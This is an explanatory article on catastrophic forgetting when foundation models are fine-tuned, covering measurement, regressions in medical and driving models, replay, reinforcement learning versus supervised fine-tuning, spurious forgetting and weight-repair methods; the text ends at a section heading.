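# Catastrophic forgetting in foundation models, and what it means for medical diagnosis and automated driving

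## What catastrophic forgetting is and why an average score can hide it

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on something new causes it to lose much of its earlier ability. Psychologists first described it in 1989, in small networks that learned sums. It now matters in practice because many AI products start from a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The first stage of training, called pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on narrower data, such as chest X-rays from one group of hospitals or video from the streets of one city.

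Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sets while trying to keep what it learned earlier. In the classical version of the problem, as defined in *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the developer trains the model on the current task at each step, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks, and wants the total error over all tasks so far to stay low. A developer who fine-tunes the previous version of a diagnostic or driving model every few months faces roughly this problem.

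### How training on new data damages old abilities

A neural network computes its answers from weights, numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise that number fastest, and moves every weight a little the opposite way. This calculation uses only the examples in the batch, so if the batch contains no old data, nothing in the step keeps the network's answers on old data from getting worse.

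Forgetting can occur even in a model with two weights. Suppose a model multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. The old data consist of one example, with inputs 1 and 1 and correct answer 2, which the weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 fit exactly. Training then moves to a new example, with inputs 1 and 0 and correct answer 0. Only *a* contributes to the model's answer of 1, so training lowers *a* and leaves *b* unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes *a* from 1 to 0.8. The squared error on the new example falls from 1 to 0.64, while the squared error on the old one rises from 0 to 0.04. Further steps bring *a* toward 0, so the model's answer to the new example approaches the correct value of 0, while its answer to the old one falls from 2 toward 1.

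The weights *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 would have fitted both examples. Training on the two in alternation finds these weights, because each drop in *a* then causes an error on the old example, and correcting that error raises *b*. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that limited capacity is not the cause of forgetting in full-sized networks either, because a network that forgets the first of two tasks when trained on them in sequence can learn both when their training data are interleaved.

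The general condition is short. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss on the new data, *g*_old for the gradient on the old data and η for the step size. For a small step,

change in old loss ≈ −η × (*g* · *g*_old)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and summing. A positive sum means the two sets of data pull the shared weights in compatible directions, and the step helps both. If the sum is negative, the step that lowers the new loss raises the old one. (When the model already fits the old data perfectly, *g*_old is zero and the first step does its damage through the curvature of the loss, as in the example above. From the second step on, the sum there is negative.) Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, turned this condition into a training method. Their program stores some old examples, checks the sign at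 every step and bends any step that fails the check. The check is only as good as the stored examples, which have to represent the old data.

Their experiments also show how large the effect can be. They trained a small network on 20 tasks in turn, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes over each task, the network's average accuracy across all 20 was 43%, compared with 89% when it was trained on the same data shuffled together. With only one pass over each task, the sequentially trained network averaged 53%, so more practice on each task made the result worse.

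### Early history

Psychology researchers discovered catastrophic forgetting while using neural networks to model human memory. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the first demonstration, which McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They trained a network on 17 sums involving the number one until it made no mistakes, then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. Within five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds only 1% were correct, and by the fifteenth none were. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, and McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" to mark this difference.

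A year later Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. Researchers had known that new learning would disturb old learning, but the size of the disturbance surprised them. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the effects of many small weight changes on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out.

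French traced the problem to networks' shared weights. A network stores everything it learns in the same set of weights, which lets it apply what it learned from one example to similar ones but also means that a change made for one example affects others. French's review reports that a network that answered every old item wrongly could often relearn the items much faster than it had first learned them, though later work found cases where it could not. Testing only a network's answers therefore does not show whether an ability is gone or can be quickly recovered. The review also describes McRae and Hetherington's finding that interference disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample from a well-structured domain. This resembles pre-training on a small scale, so it gave some reason to hope that foundation models would forget less, although fine-tuning experiments on large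 language models still find losses.

### The trade-off and the three families of remedy

Freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting but also stops the model from learning anything new. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma, and most remedies gain stability by giving up some plasticity. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes an example in image classification, where an adjustment that protects the categories a model has already learned can leave it undertrained on the new ones.

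The remedies fall into three families:

- Replay mixes old data, or imitations of old data, into the new training so that earlier abilities get practice.
- Penalty methods, of which elastic weight consolidation is the best known, add a cost for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks.
- Separate-parameter methods give new tasks weights of their own and leave the old weights frozen.

Retraining from scratch on all the data avoids catastrophic forgetting, and van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry often do this periodically despite the expense. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's foundation model can rarely do so, because it would need the original pre-training data and the computing budget to train on it.

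### Measuring the loss: backward transfer

Most work before 2017 reported a single figure, the average score over all tasks at the end of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato objected that this figure does not separate a model that learned a task and lost it from one that never learned it. They proposed testing the model on every task after each stage of training. Let *R*(*j*, *i*) be the score on task *i* after training on task *j*, and let *T* be the number of tasks. Backward transfer is then

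BWT = [ Σ ( *R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*) ) ] / (*T* − 1), with the sum running from *i* = 1 to *T* − 1.

Backward transfer is the average change in a model's scores on earlier tasks, measured from just after it learned each task to the end of training. A negative value means forgetting. For example, a model might score 90 on task 1 and 85 on task 2 just after learning each, then 60 and 80 after training on task 3. The differences are −30 and −5, so backward transfer is −35 / 2 = −17.5 points. If the model scores 94 on task 3, its final average is 78, which doesn't show that its score on task 1 fell from 90 to 60.

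Backward transfer is an average, so it too can hide forgetting. If task 1 had dropped from 90 to 80 while task 2 rose from 85 to 95, the result would be zero. It can also make a model that learned little look good. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each of the 20 digit tasks its own small network, backward transfer was zero by construction, but average accuracy was only between 56% and 67%. Backward transfer should therefore be reported with the accuracy figures.

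Forgetting is harder to detect in foundation models because nobody has a list of the earlier tasks. Pre-training gives a model abilities that its developer never named or scored. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, summarises an October 2025 seminar where researchers concluded that broad test suites are very expensive to run and still cover such a model's abilities only sparsely. A test can cost more than the fine-tuning it is meant to check. One participant, Joost van de Weijer, reported forgetting in image-generating models even after updates that required only small changes to the weights.

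### How an average hides a loss

An average score can also hide forgetting within a single task. Suppose a hospital tests two versions of a model on 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 9,900 show common conditions and 100 show a rare finding.

| | X-rays | Correct, old version | Correct, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 9,900 | 8,910 (90%) | 9,108 (92%) |
| Rare finding | 100 | 80 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
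| All | 10,000 | 8,990 (89.9%) | 9,148 (91.5%) |

Overall accuracy rises by about 1.6 points while accuracy on the rare finding halves. Rare cases make up 1% of the test, so their 40-point fall lowers the total by only 0.4 points, while the 2-point gain on common cases raises it by almost 2. Even a version that missed every rare case would score 91.1% overall, which is higher than the original model's score.

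Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does, but accuracy weights all errors equally. The 198 additional correct answers might concern findings that a radiologist would have caught anyway, while the 40 additional misses might be collapsed lungs. Reporting accuracy separately for each group exposes the loss, but only if someone identified the group beforehand and collected enough cases of it.

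Comparing the two versions case by case catches more regressions, which are cases the earlier version handled correctly and the updated version does not, whatever the cause. Machine-learning papers often call them negative flips. The X-ray example contains at least 40 regressions among the rare cases. The common cases could contain hundreds more, because a net gain of 198 can result from 600 corrections and 402 new mistakes. Published regression rates are not always comparable, because papers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of regressions by all test cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases the old version got right, which gives a higher figure for the same pair of models. For the rare X-rays, 40 regressions would be 40%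 by the first definition and 50% by the second.

### Forgetting, distribution shift and other regressions

A model in use can get worse in three ways that people often lump together, and each calls for a different response.

A locked model, meaning a deployed model that does not change with use, can lose accuracy when a hospital replaces its scanner or starts treating different patients. This is distribution shift, a change in the data the model receives. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined it with the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The model in the study, a fairly small network and not a foundation model, predicted which inpatients would die within two weeks. Its score was the probability that it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is chance. When the number of tests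 for one blood marker of heart strain changed at one hospital, the score fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system, even though the model's weights had not changed. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of decay "time-shift forgetting". The name is unfortunate, because the model would still perform as well as before on the old data.

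Forgetting in the strict sense requires further training, and the Toronto study found this too. In a simulated deployment, updating the model whenever the data shifted worked better than leaving it unchanged, but longer training during the updates led to catastrophic forgetting and to overfitting, in which a model fits its particular training examples too closely. Fine-tuning on growing amounts of data from community hospitals also steadily lowered performance at the academic ones. Updating a model to correct for distribution shift can therefore cause forgetting, and a developer who looks only at recent patients will see the improvement but not the forgetting.

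Many regressions have nothing to do with either. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, yet on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. If each model was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would turn about 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong. Neither network had forgotten anything, because neither was trained from the other. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the regression rate is also high when developers return to the pre-trained model and fine-tune it again on the old and new data together, even though the training includes every old example. A maker can also cause regressions without changing the model's weights, for instance by raising the score at which the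 software flags an X-ray as suspicious.

Researchers can distinguish distribution shift, regression and forgetting by comparing a model's results across versions and datasets. Running the old version on old and new data reveals distribution shift, and running both versions on the same old data reveals regressions. To attribute those regressions to forgetting, researchers also need to know that the new version came from further training of the old one and that nothing else changed. Ideally, they would also show that the drop in performance shrinks when old data are added back to the training mix. Laboratory experiments can meet these conditions. Outsiders investigating a failure in a clinic or on a road usually have neither the earlier version nor the training records, so a report that a product "got worse after the update" establishes a regression at most.

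### Why models need updates, and why old tests do not carry over

Makers of medical models can't easily avoid the risks of updating by leaving a model alone, because its performance may decline as conditions change. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* lists several reasons a validated system may decline, including new staining protocols that alter the look of tissue, scanner upgrades, changing patient populations and emerging variants of disease. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* adds that a model can underperform from its first day in a new clinic because the clinic differs from the places that supplied its training data. It is uncertain how common such decline is. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found deterioration over time in 91% of 128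 combinations of model and data set, drawn from several fields, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. Makers of driving software face similar pressure to update because of new cities, road layouts, weather and sensors, and because some faults are found only in traffic. Makers in both fields also update when a better foundation model becomes available.

Test results for one version of a model may not hold after an update. The tests evaluated one set of weights, and fine-tuning may change all of them. Because the weights are shared across tasks, no one can identify the part of the model that handles the rare finding and confirm that the update left it unchanged. *Validation is not enough* criticises the habit of treating a one-time validation of clinical AI as evidence of lasting reliability, mainly for models whose surroundings change. Such a validation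 is even weaker evidence for an updated model, because the model itself has changed.

Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of older and newer language models, each pair consisting of ordinary releases from the same family. The models were openly available and had seven to nine billion weights. Average accuracy rose in every pair, by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. The newer versions differed from the older in training data, training method and sometimes size, so we can't tell from the study how much of this was forgetting. Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign, such as the new model's low confidence in an answer, that would identify the broken answers in advance, but none worked across all tasks and updates. In one trial they sent the riskiest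 tenth of questions back to the old version, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain.

Without a dependable warning sign, the maker has to retest the model and be able to restore the earlier version. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that pathology departments carry out an impact assessment after any change of scanner, stain, software or model, validate again if the assessment shows a need, and have a documented plan for restoring the previous version.

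## How much language models lose when they are fine-tuned

Controlled experiments can separate forgetting from other differences between two versions of a model. Researchers test a model, train it further on data they have chosen, and then repeat the tests. The losses range from almost nothing to nearly all of an ability, and much of the research is about why they vary so widely.

### Early measurements on models with 1 to 7 billion weights

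Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained several openly available models on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions about a passage, writing explanations, and writing headlines under constraints such as a required word. The training included no old data. After each task, the researchers tested the models on general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

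The models learned the new tasks. For instance, the largest BLOOMZ model's score for writing explanations had risen from 51 to 69 by the end. But general abilities fell in every model. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers before the first task and after the last.

| Model | Weights | General knowledge | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 36.8 → 27.3 |
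| BLOOMZ | 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

Luo and colleagues concluded that forgetting gets worse as models grow from 1 to 7 billion weights. They measured forgetting as the relative fall from the original model's score, averaged over the five stages. On general knowledge, it rose from 9.5% for the smallest BLOOMZ to 18.4% for the largest. However, the knowledge test offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and all four sizes of BLOOMZ finished between 23.8% and 25.6%. The largest model fell further mainly because it started higher, as Luo and colleagues suggest. Because all four ended at about the level of guessing, the test can't show which of them forgot more.

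A second conclusion was that broad instruction training protects a model from later forgetting. Alpaca, which is LLaMA with extra training on 52,000 varied instructions, lost far less than LLaMA did. In the experiment's other pair, however, the model without instruction training, BLOOM, lost a smaller share of its scores than BLOOMZ in all three areas, though the two finished within two points of each other.

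### Test scores can hide changed answers

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, argued that test scores are a poor measure of forgetting. He fine-tuned Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion weights, on 6,400 examples of general instructions. Its accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the old and new versions chose the same answer to just 67.2% of the questions. That is a much larger change than the two-point drop suggests, though not all of it was loss. The accuracy figures imply that at most about 17% of all answers went from right to wrong, and the other changes were from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

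Kalajdzievski therefore compared the fine-tuned model with the original model instead of with the correct answers. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each point in a set of Wikipedia articles, he treated the original model's prediction as the right answer and computed the fine-tuned model's loss against it. This loss, a form of cross-entropy, rises whenever the fine-tuned model's predictions move away from the original model's.

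Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, one with *r* columns and the other with *r* rows. With *r* = 8, these contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original matrix. Since LoRA trains so few numbers, it seemed reasonable to expect less forgetting than from full fine-tuning.

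Kalajdzievski varied *r* from 8 to 256 and trained on either the instruction data or 100 news articles published after Llama 2's release. Forgetting grew with both the number of trained weights and the number of training steps, following a curve called a shifted power law. But neither made much difference between models that fitted the new data equally well. Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the fine-tuning loss fell, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fitted line or curve accounts for) of 0.95 for the instructions and 0.97 for the news.

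If that relationship holds generally, stopping early or training fewer weights reduces forgetting only by reducing what the model learns. But the result comes from one model, and the measure used counts improvements and harmless changes of wording as forgetting. The result also describes ordinary fine-tuning on new data alone, but developers can change the data.

### Mixing old data back in

Replay works surprisingly well in small amounts. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pre-trained five language models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights. They then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and computer code, while varying the amount of new text and the share of pre-training data in the mix. In 1,500 runs, they measured forgetting as the rise in the model's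 loss on its original pre-training text. A single formula fitted the results closely:

loss after = loss before + *A* × *D*^β / ((1 + *B* × *p*) × *N*)^α + *E*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens of new text and *p* the share of old data in the mix. The other letters are constants that differ by type of text. With more new text, the model trains for longer before it stops improving, so it forgets more. A larger model forgets less. Mixing in old data reduces forgetting in the same way as making the model larger, and *B* sets the strength of this effect.

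With the constants for scientific papers, 30 million tokens of new text and no old data, the formula predicts that the smallest model's loss on its pre-training text rises by about 0.68, so the probability it gives to the correct next token roughly halves on average. For the largest model, the loss rises by about 0.11 and the probability falls by about a tenth. If 1% of the mix is old data, the rises shrink to about 0.22 and 0.07. Old data helps most when the new text looks least like the pre-training data. Including 1% cuts the part of the rise that depends on the mix by a factor of about 28 for mathematics problems, but only by half for Wikipedia articles.

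Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing in 1% old data is enough to prevent forgetting of the pre-training set, with almost no harm to learning. "Prevent" is slightly too strong, because the constant *E*, about 0.05, remains in the formula whatever the mix. They attribute this constant partly to restarting training at a higher learning rate than the one pre-training ended with. Little old text was needed, about 600,000 tokens in one run, but it had to be varied. When they repeated a limited supply of old text many times, the model began to memorise it and the protection against forgetting weakened.

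According to the survey by Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues continued the pre-training of models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. When they mixed in a small share of the old text, a technique called replay, and used a suitable learning-rate schedule, performance on the original data fell by a nearly negligible amount. For developers who lack the original data, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested an approximate form of replay together with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The combination almost eliminated forgetting and only slightly reduced what the model learned.

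*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses replay in a simplified model whose behaviour is a mixture of an old part and a new part. In this model, training on new examples alone drives the old share to zero. When old examples are mixed in, the old share settles at their share of the training data, so training data with 1% old examples would preserve only 1% of the old behaviour. Bethune and colleagues found that replay protected old behaviour much better than this, probably because a real language model can use the input to determine whether old or new behaviour is appropriate. That suggests replay will protect an old ability least when the old and new inputs look alike.

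A model can also forget a rare skill while its loss on pre-training text stays low, because that loss is an average over many kinds of text.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

All the experiments so far fine-tuned models on text the models had not generated. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

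In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much the two methods make a model forget. They trained a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They measured its earlier abilities with six standard tests covering common-sense reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. In reinforcement learning, they scored each answer as right or wrong and added no penalty for moving away from the original model.

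A fair comparison of forgetting between fine-tuning methods has to hold performance on the new task constant, because a model can keep its old abilities by learning nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and, for each method, plotted the best scores on tests of old abilities at each level of performance on the new task. As performance on the new task improved, these scores stayed almost flat with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a steep loss of old abilities. In the other two tasks, the supervised models kept some of their old abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task.

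Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated robot. They started with OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights that takes camera images and instructions and outputs arm movements. They trained it to pick up a can and then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The supervised version learned from successful attempts by another robot model, while the reinforcement learning version practised on its own. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and damaged the old one much less than supervised training did.

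*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues. They trained a model to navigate city streets using compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right" instead. Before training, the model chose the correct step in the left/right test 80.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

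### KL divergence and a worked example

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less. To measure the change they used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same possible answers. For probabilities *P* and *Q*,

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) × ln( *P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*) )

where the sum runs over every possible answer *y*. The result is zero if *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The order matters: KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) and KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) usually differ.

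Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the base model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.1 and C with 0.3. A and B are both correct. There are many ways to make the model always right. One is to drop C and rescale the other two, which gives A a probability of 0.857 and B 0.143. Another is to answer B every time. Both score 100% on the new task, but they lie at very different distances from the base model:

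- Dropping C gives KL(tuned ‖ base) = 0.857 × ln(0.857 / 0.6) + 0.143 × ln(0.143 / 0.1) = 0.36 nats.
- Always answering B gives KL(tuned ‖ base) = 1 × ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30 nats.

Reinforcement learning tends toward the first solution. The model produces A six times as often as B, so training reinforces A more often and doesn't push the model to abandon it. In supervised fine-tuning, the outcome depends on which answer the annotator chose. If the annotator always chose B, the model learns to answer B and has to unlearn A, a correct answer that it already produced more often.

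The paper uses KL divergence in both directions. Its theory, like the calculation above, puts the fine-tuned model first, but its empirical rule for predicting forgetting uses KL(base ‖ tuned), averaged over questions from the new task. In this direction, both solutions above have infinite divergence, because the base model sometimes answers C and the tuned model never does. The divergence is finite in practice, because language models don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero. If each answer that training discourages keeps a probability of 0.01, the two divergences are about 0.78 and 3.25 nats, so the first solution is still much closer to the base model.

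### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, so Shenfeld and colleagues ran their most thorough tests on a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even answer as correct for an even digit and any odd answer as correct for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothing.

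On the digits, the results from both training methods fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, with an R² of 0.96. Measuring KL in the other direction predicted forgetting almost as well, at 0.93. The total size of the weight changes was a much worse predictor, at 0.34, and changes in the network's internal activity reached at most 0.55. For the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71, a clear relationship that leaves more than a quarter of the variation in forgetting unexplained.

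A further experiment gives better evidence that a smaller KL divergence causes less forgetting, which an R² alone can't show. The digit task was simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate, for each image, the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another trial, supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

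They also tested which feature of reinforcement learning keeps the change small. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on its own answers and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. They ran four methods on the chemistry questions, covering every combination of these two features. The methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they also used wrong answers.

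The mathematical argument has three steps. First, if a model generates answers and discards the wrong ones, the remaining answers follow its original probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, which in the example is −ln(0.7), or about 0.36. Second, each step of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scoring moves the model toward this distribution. Third, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the always-correct model closest to the original. Neural networks don't generally satisfy those conditions, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome. It also covers only the change on the new task, and why that change should damage unrelated abilities remains unexplained.

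The supervised runs might have caused less forgetting if their example answers had been closer in style to the model's own. The answers came from more capable models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and their style probably differed a good deal from that of a model with 3 billion weights. Reinforcement learning also has a limit. It works only if the model produces a correct answer at least occasionally, so it can't teach a fact that the model never produces.

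### Later tests of the KL result

If the rule held generally, a developer could estimate forgetting from the new data alone. Later results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the rule on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On one set of new facts, KL divergence correlated moderately with forgetting of mathematics and instruction following. On a set of biomedical questions, the correlation with forgetting was often negative. Each correlation rested on only six results, so this is weak evidence against the rule, but it shows that the fit from the digit experiment can't be assumed for other models and data.

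*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives supporting evidence from larger models. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights, and a Mistral model, on school mathematics problems, using gentle and aggressive settings. The models became less helpful in general and worse at refusing harmful requests as their KL divergence from the starting model grew. Helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models at about 0.3 nats per token. However, more aggressive training increases both KL divergence and forgetting, so this experiment can't show that one causes the other.

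The finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting has held up better. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1 family that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. The models had lost so little of their ability to follow instructions that the paper's own remedy was not worth applying. This was only one test of one ability, but it used models outside the original experiment.

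Theorists disagree about how much of the reduction in forgetting is due to reinforcement learning itself. Lambert describes an explanation by Chen and colleagues in which supervised training penalises the model for giving low probability to likely example answers, so it moves probability away from old behaviour to cover them. Reinforcement learning uses only the model's own outputs, so it can shift one part of the model's behaviour and leave the rest alone. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* reaches a similar result mathematically, but it gives reinforcement learning a target that already includes the old behaviour and gives supervised training only new data. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) objects to a theoretical comparison of this kind on the same grounds, that the outcome depends on the targets as well as the training methods.

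### Forgetting that leaves the knowledge in place

The street-navigation model may have fallen to 1.3% because it kept answering in compass directions after the instructions changed, not because it lost its ability to work out directions. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that many measured losses are of this type. They use "spurious forgetting" to describe a model that keeps its knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to a task.

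To separate the two, they needed to know exactly which facts a model had learned and when, so they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions and answers about the same people. Next, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

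Zheng and colleagues then tried to recover the lost answers by training the damaged model for one pass on half of the original questions and testing it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model could get them right only if it still held the facts. Recovered accuracy was close to 100% after the first 150 steps of the new task and 96% at the end, so almost all the knowledge had survived, even though the model could no longer use most of it without retraining.

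Because the weight changes pointed to the lower layers, which process the text first, Zheng and colleagues froze some of them during the new task. In the best version, they froze seven layers and stopped training once the model had learned the new questions, which raised accuracy on the old ones from 11% to 44%. Elastic weight consolidation gave only 13% when the model had learned the new questions about as well. Replay worked far better than either method. Mixing in 20% of the old data gave 77%, and mixing in 50% gave 81%.

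Freezing layers helped with some kinds of new training and hurt with others. On a sequence of eight varied tasks, freezing three layers of a Llama 3 model raised its final average score from 47% to 53%. When the model had to learn new facts, freezing six layers cut its success rate from 62% to 51%.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) offers a possible reason why such losses are easy to reverse. It suggests that fine-tuning mainly disturbs the first few tokens of an answer. If those are wrong, the rest of the answer goes wrong too, even if the model could have completed a better beginning correctly. A little retraining would then be enough to correct those first tokens.

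The evidence that knowledge stays intact is strongest for the invented biographies. Real abilities, such as interpreting a scan, are harder to separate into facts and a way of answering questions about them. The recovery test also used half of the old questions, far more than a developer who has lost the old data could supply. But some repairs need very little data. Zheng and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to restore a chat model's refusals of harmful requests after ten others had removed them.

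Whether fine-tuning erased knowledge or only made it inaccessible makes no difference to someone using the deployed model. A doctor who asks about a rare disease gets the same wrong answer either way, and can't retrain the model to find out which happened. The distinction is useful to the developer, who may be able to restore inaccessible knowledge with little retraining. But the developer must first notice the loss, then test and release another version.

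### Repairing a model without retraining it

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) shows that a developer can recover some lost abilities without any training data. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, separately on seven tasks. They then tested each of the 14 fine-tuned models on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 results, 55 improved by at least 3 percentage points, 30 fell by at least 3, and 41 changed by less than 3.

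Fine-tuning made 13 of the 14 models clearly worse on at least one benchmark, though an average would have made it look harmless or even helpful. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical exam questions cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. A drop that steep could be due as much to a change in how the model answers as to a loss of arithmetic ability.

Their repair method, DG-Hard, needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It works on one weight matrix at a time:

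1. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the matrix of changes.
2. Break this matrix down into a sum of simple patterns, each with a number for its strength, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
3. Keep only the patterns stronger than a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.9 times the median strength.
4. Add the remaining changes back to the old weights.

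The repair is based on the assumption that useful learning is concentrated in a few strong patterns, while the many weak ones are mostly random residue from training. On average, the repair reversed 81% of the damage. It kept 73% of the incidental improvements on other benchmarks and 97% of the accuracy on the new task. A simpler method, which takes a weighted average of the old and new weights, reversed 76% of the damage but kept only 56% of the improvements.

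These averages also hide some failures. In the worst case, the repair recovered 88% of the drop in the mathematics score, bringing it back to about 82%, still 11 points below the original. Weighted averaging recovered slightly more of that drop, 92%. After the repair, about 6 of the 41 results that fine-tuning had left unchanged were at least 3 points below the original model. The repair can therefore cause regressions of its own, so a repaired model needs the same testing as any other update.

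The success of the repair is also weak evidence that the forgetting was spurious. DG-Hard moves the weights part of the way back to the original model, which still has the lost ability, so the recovered ability may have come from there. Zheng and colleagues used only the damaged model, so what they recovered must have been in it. Only someone with access to the original weights can use DG-Hard.

### Whether large models forget less

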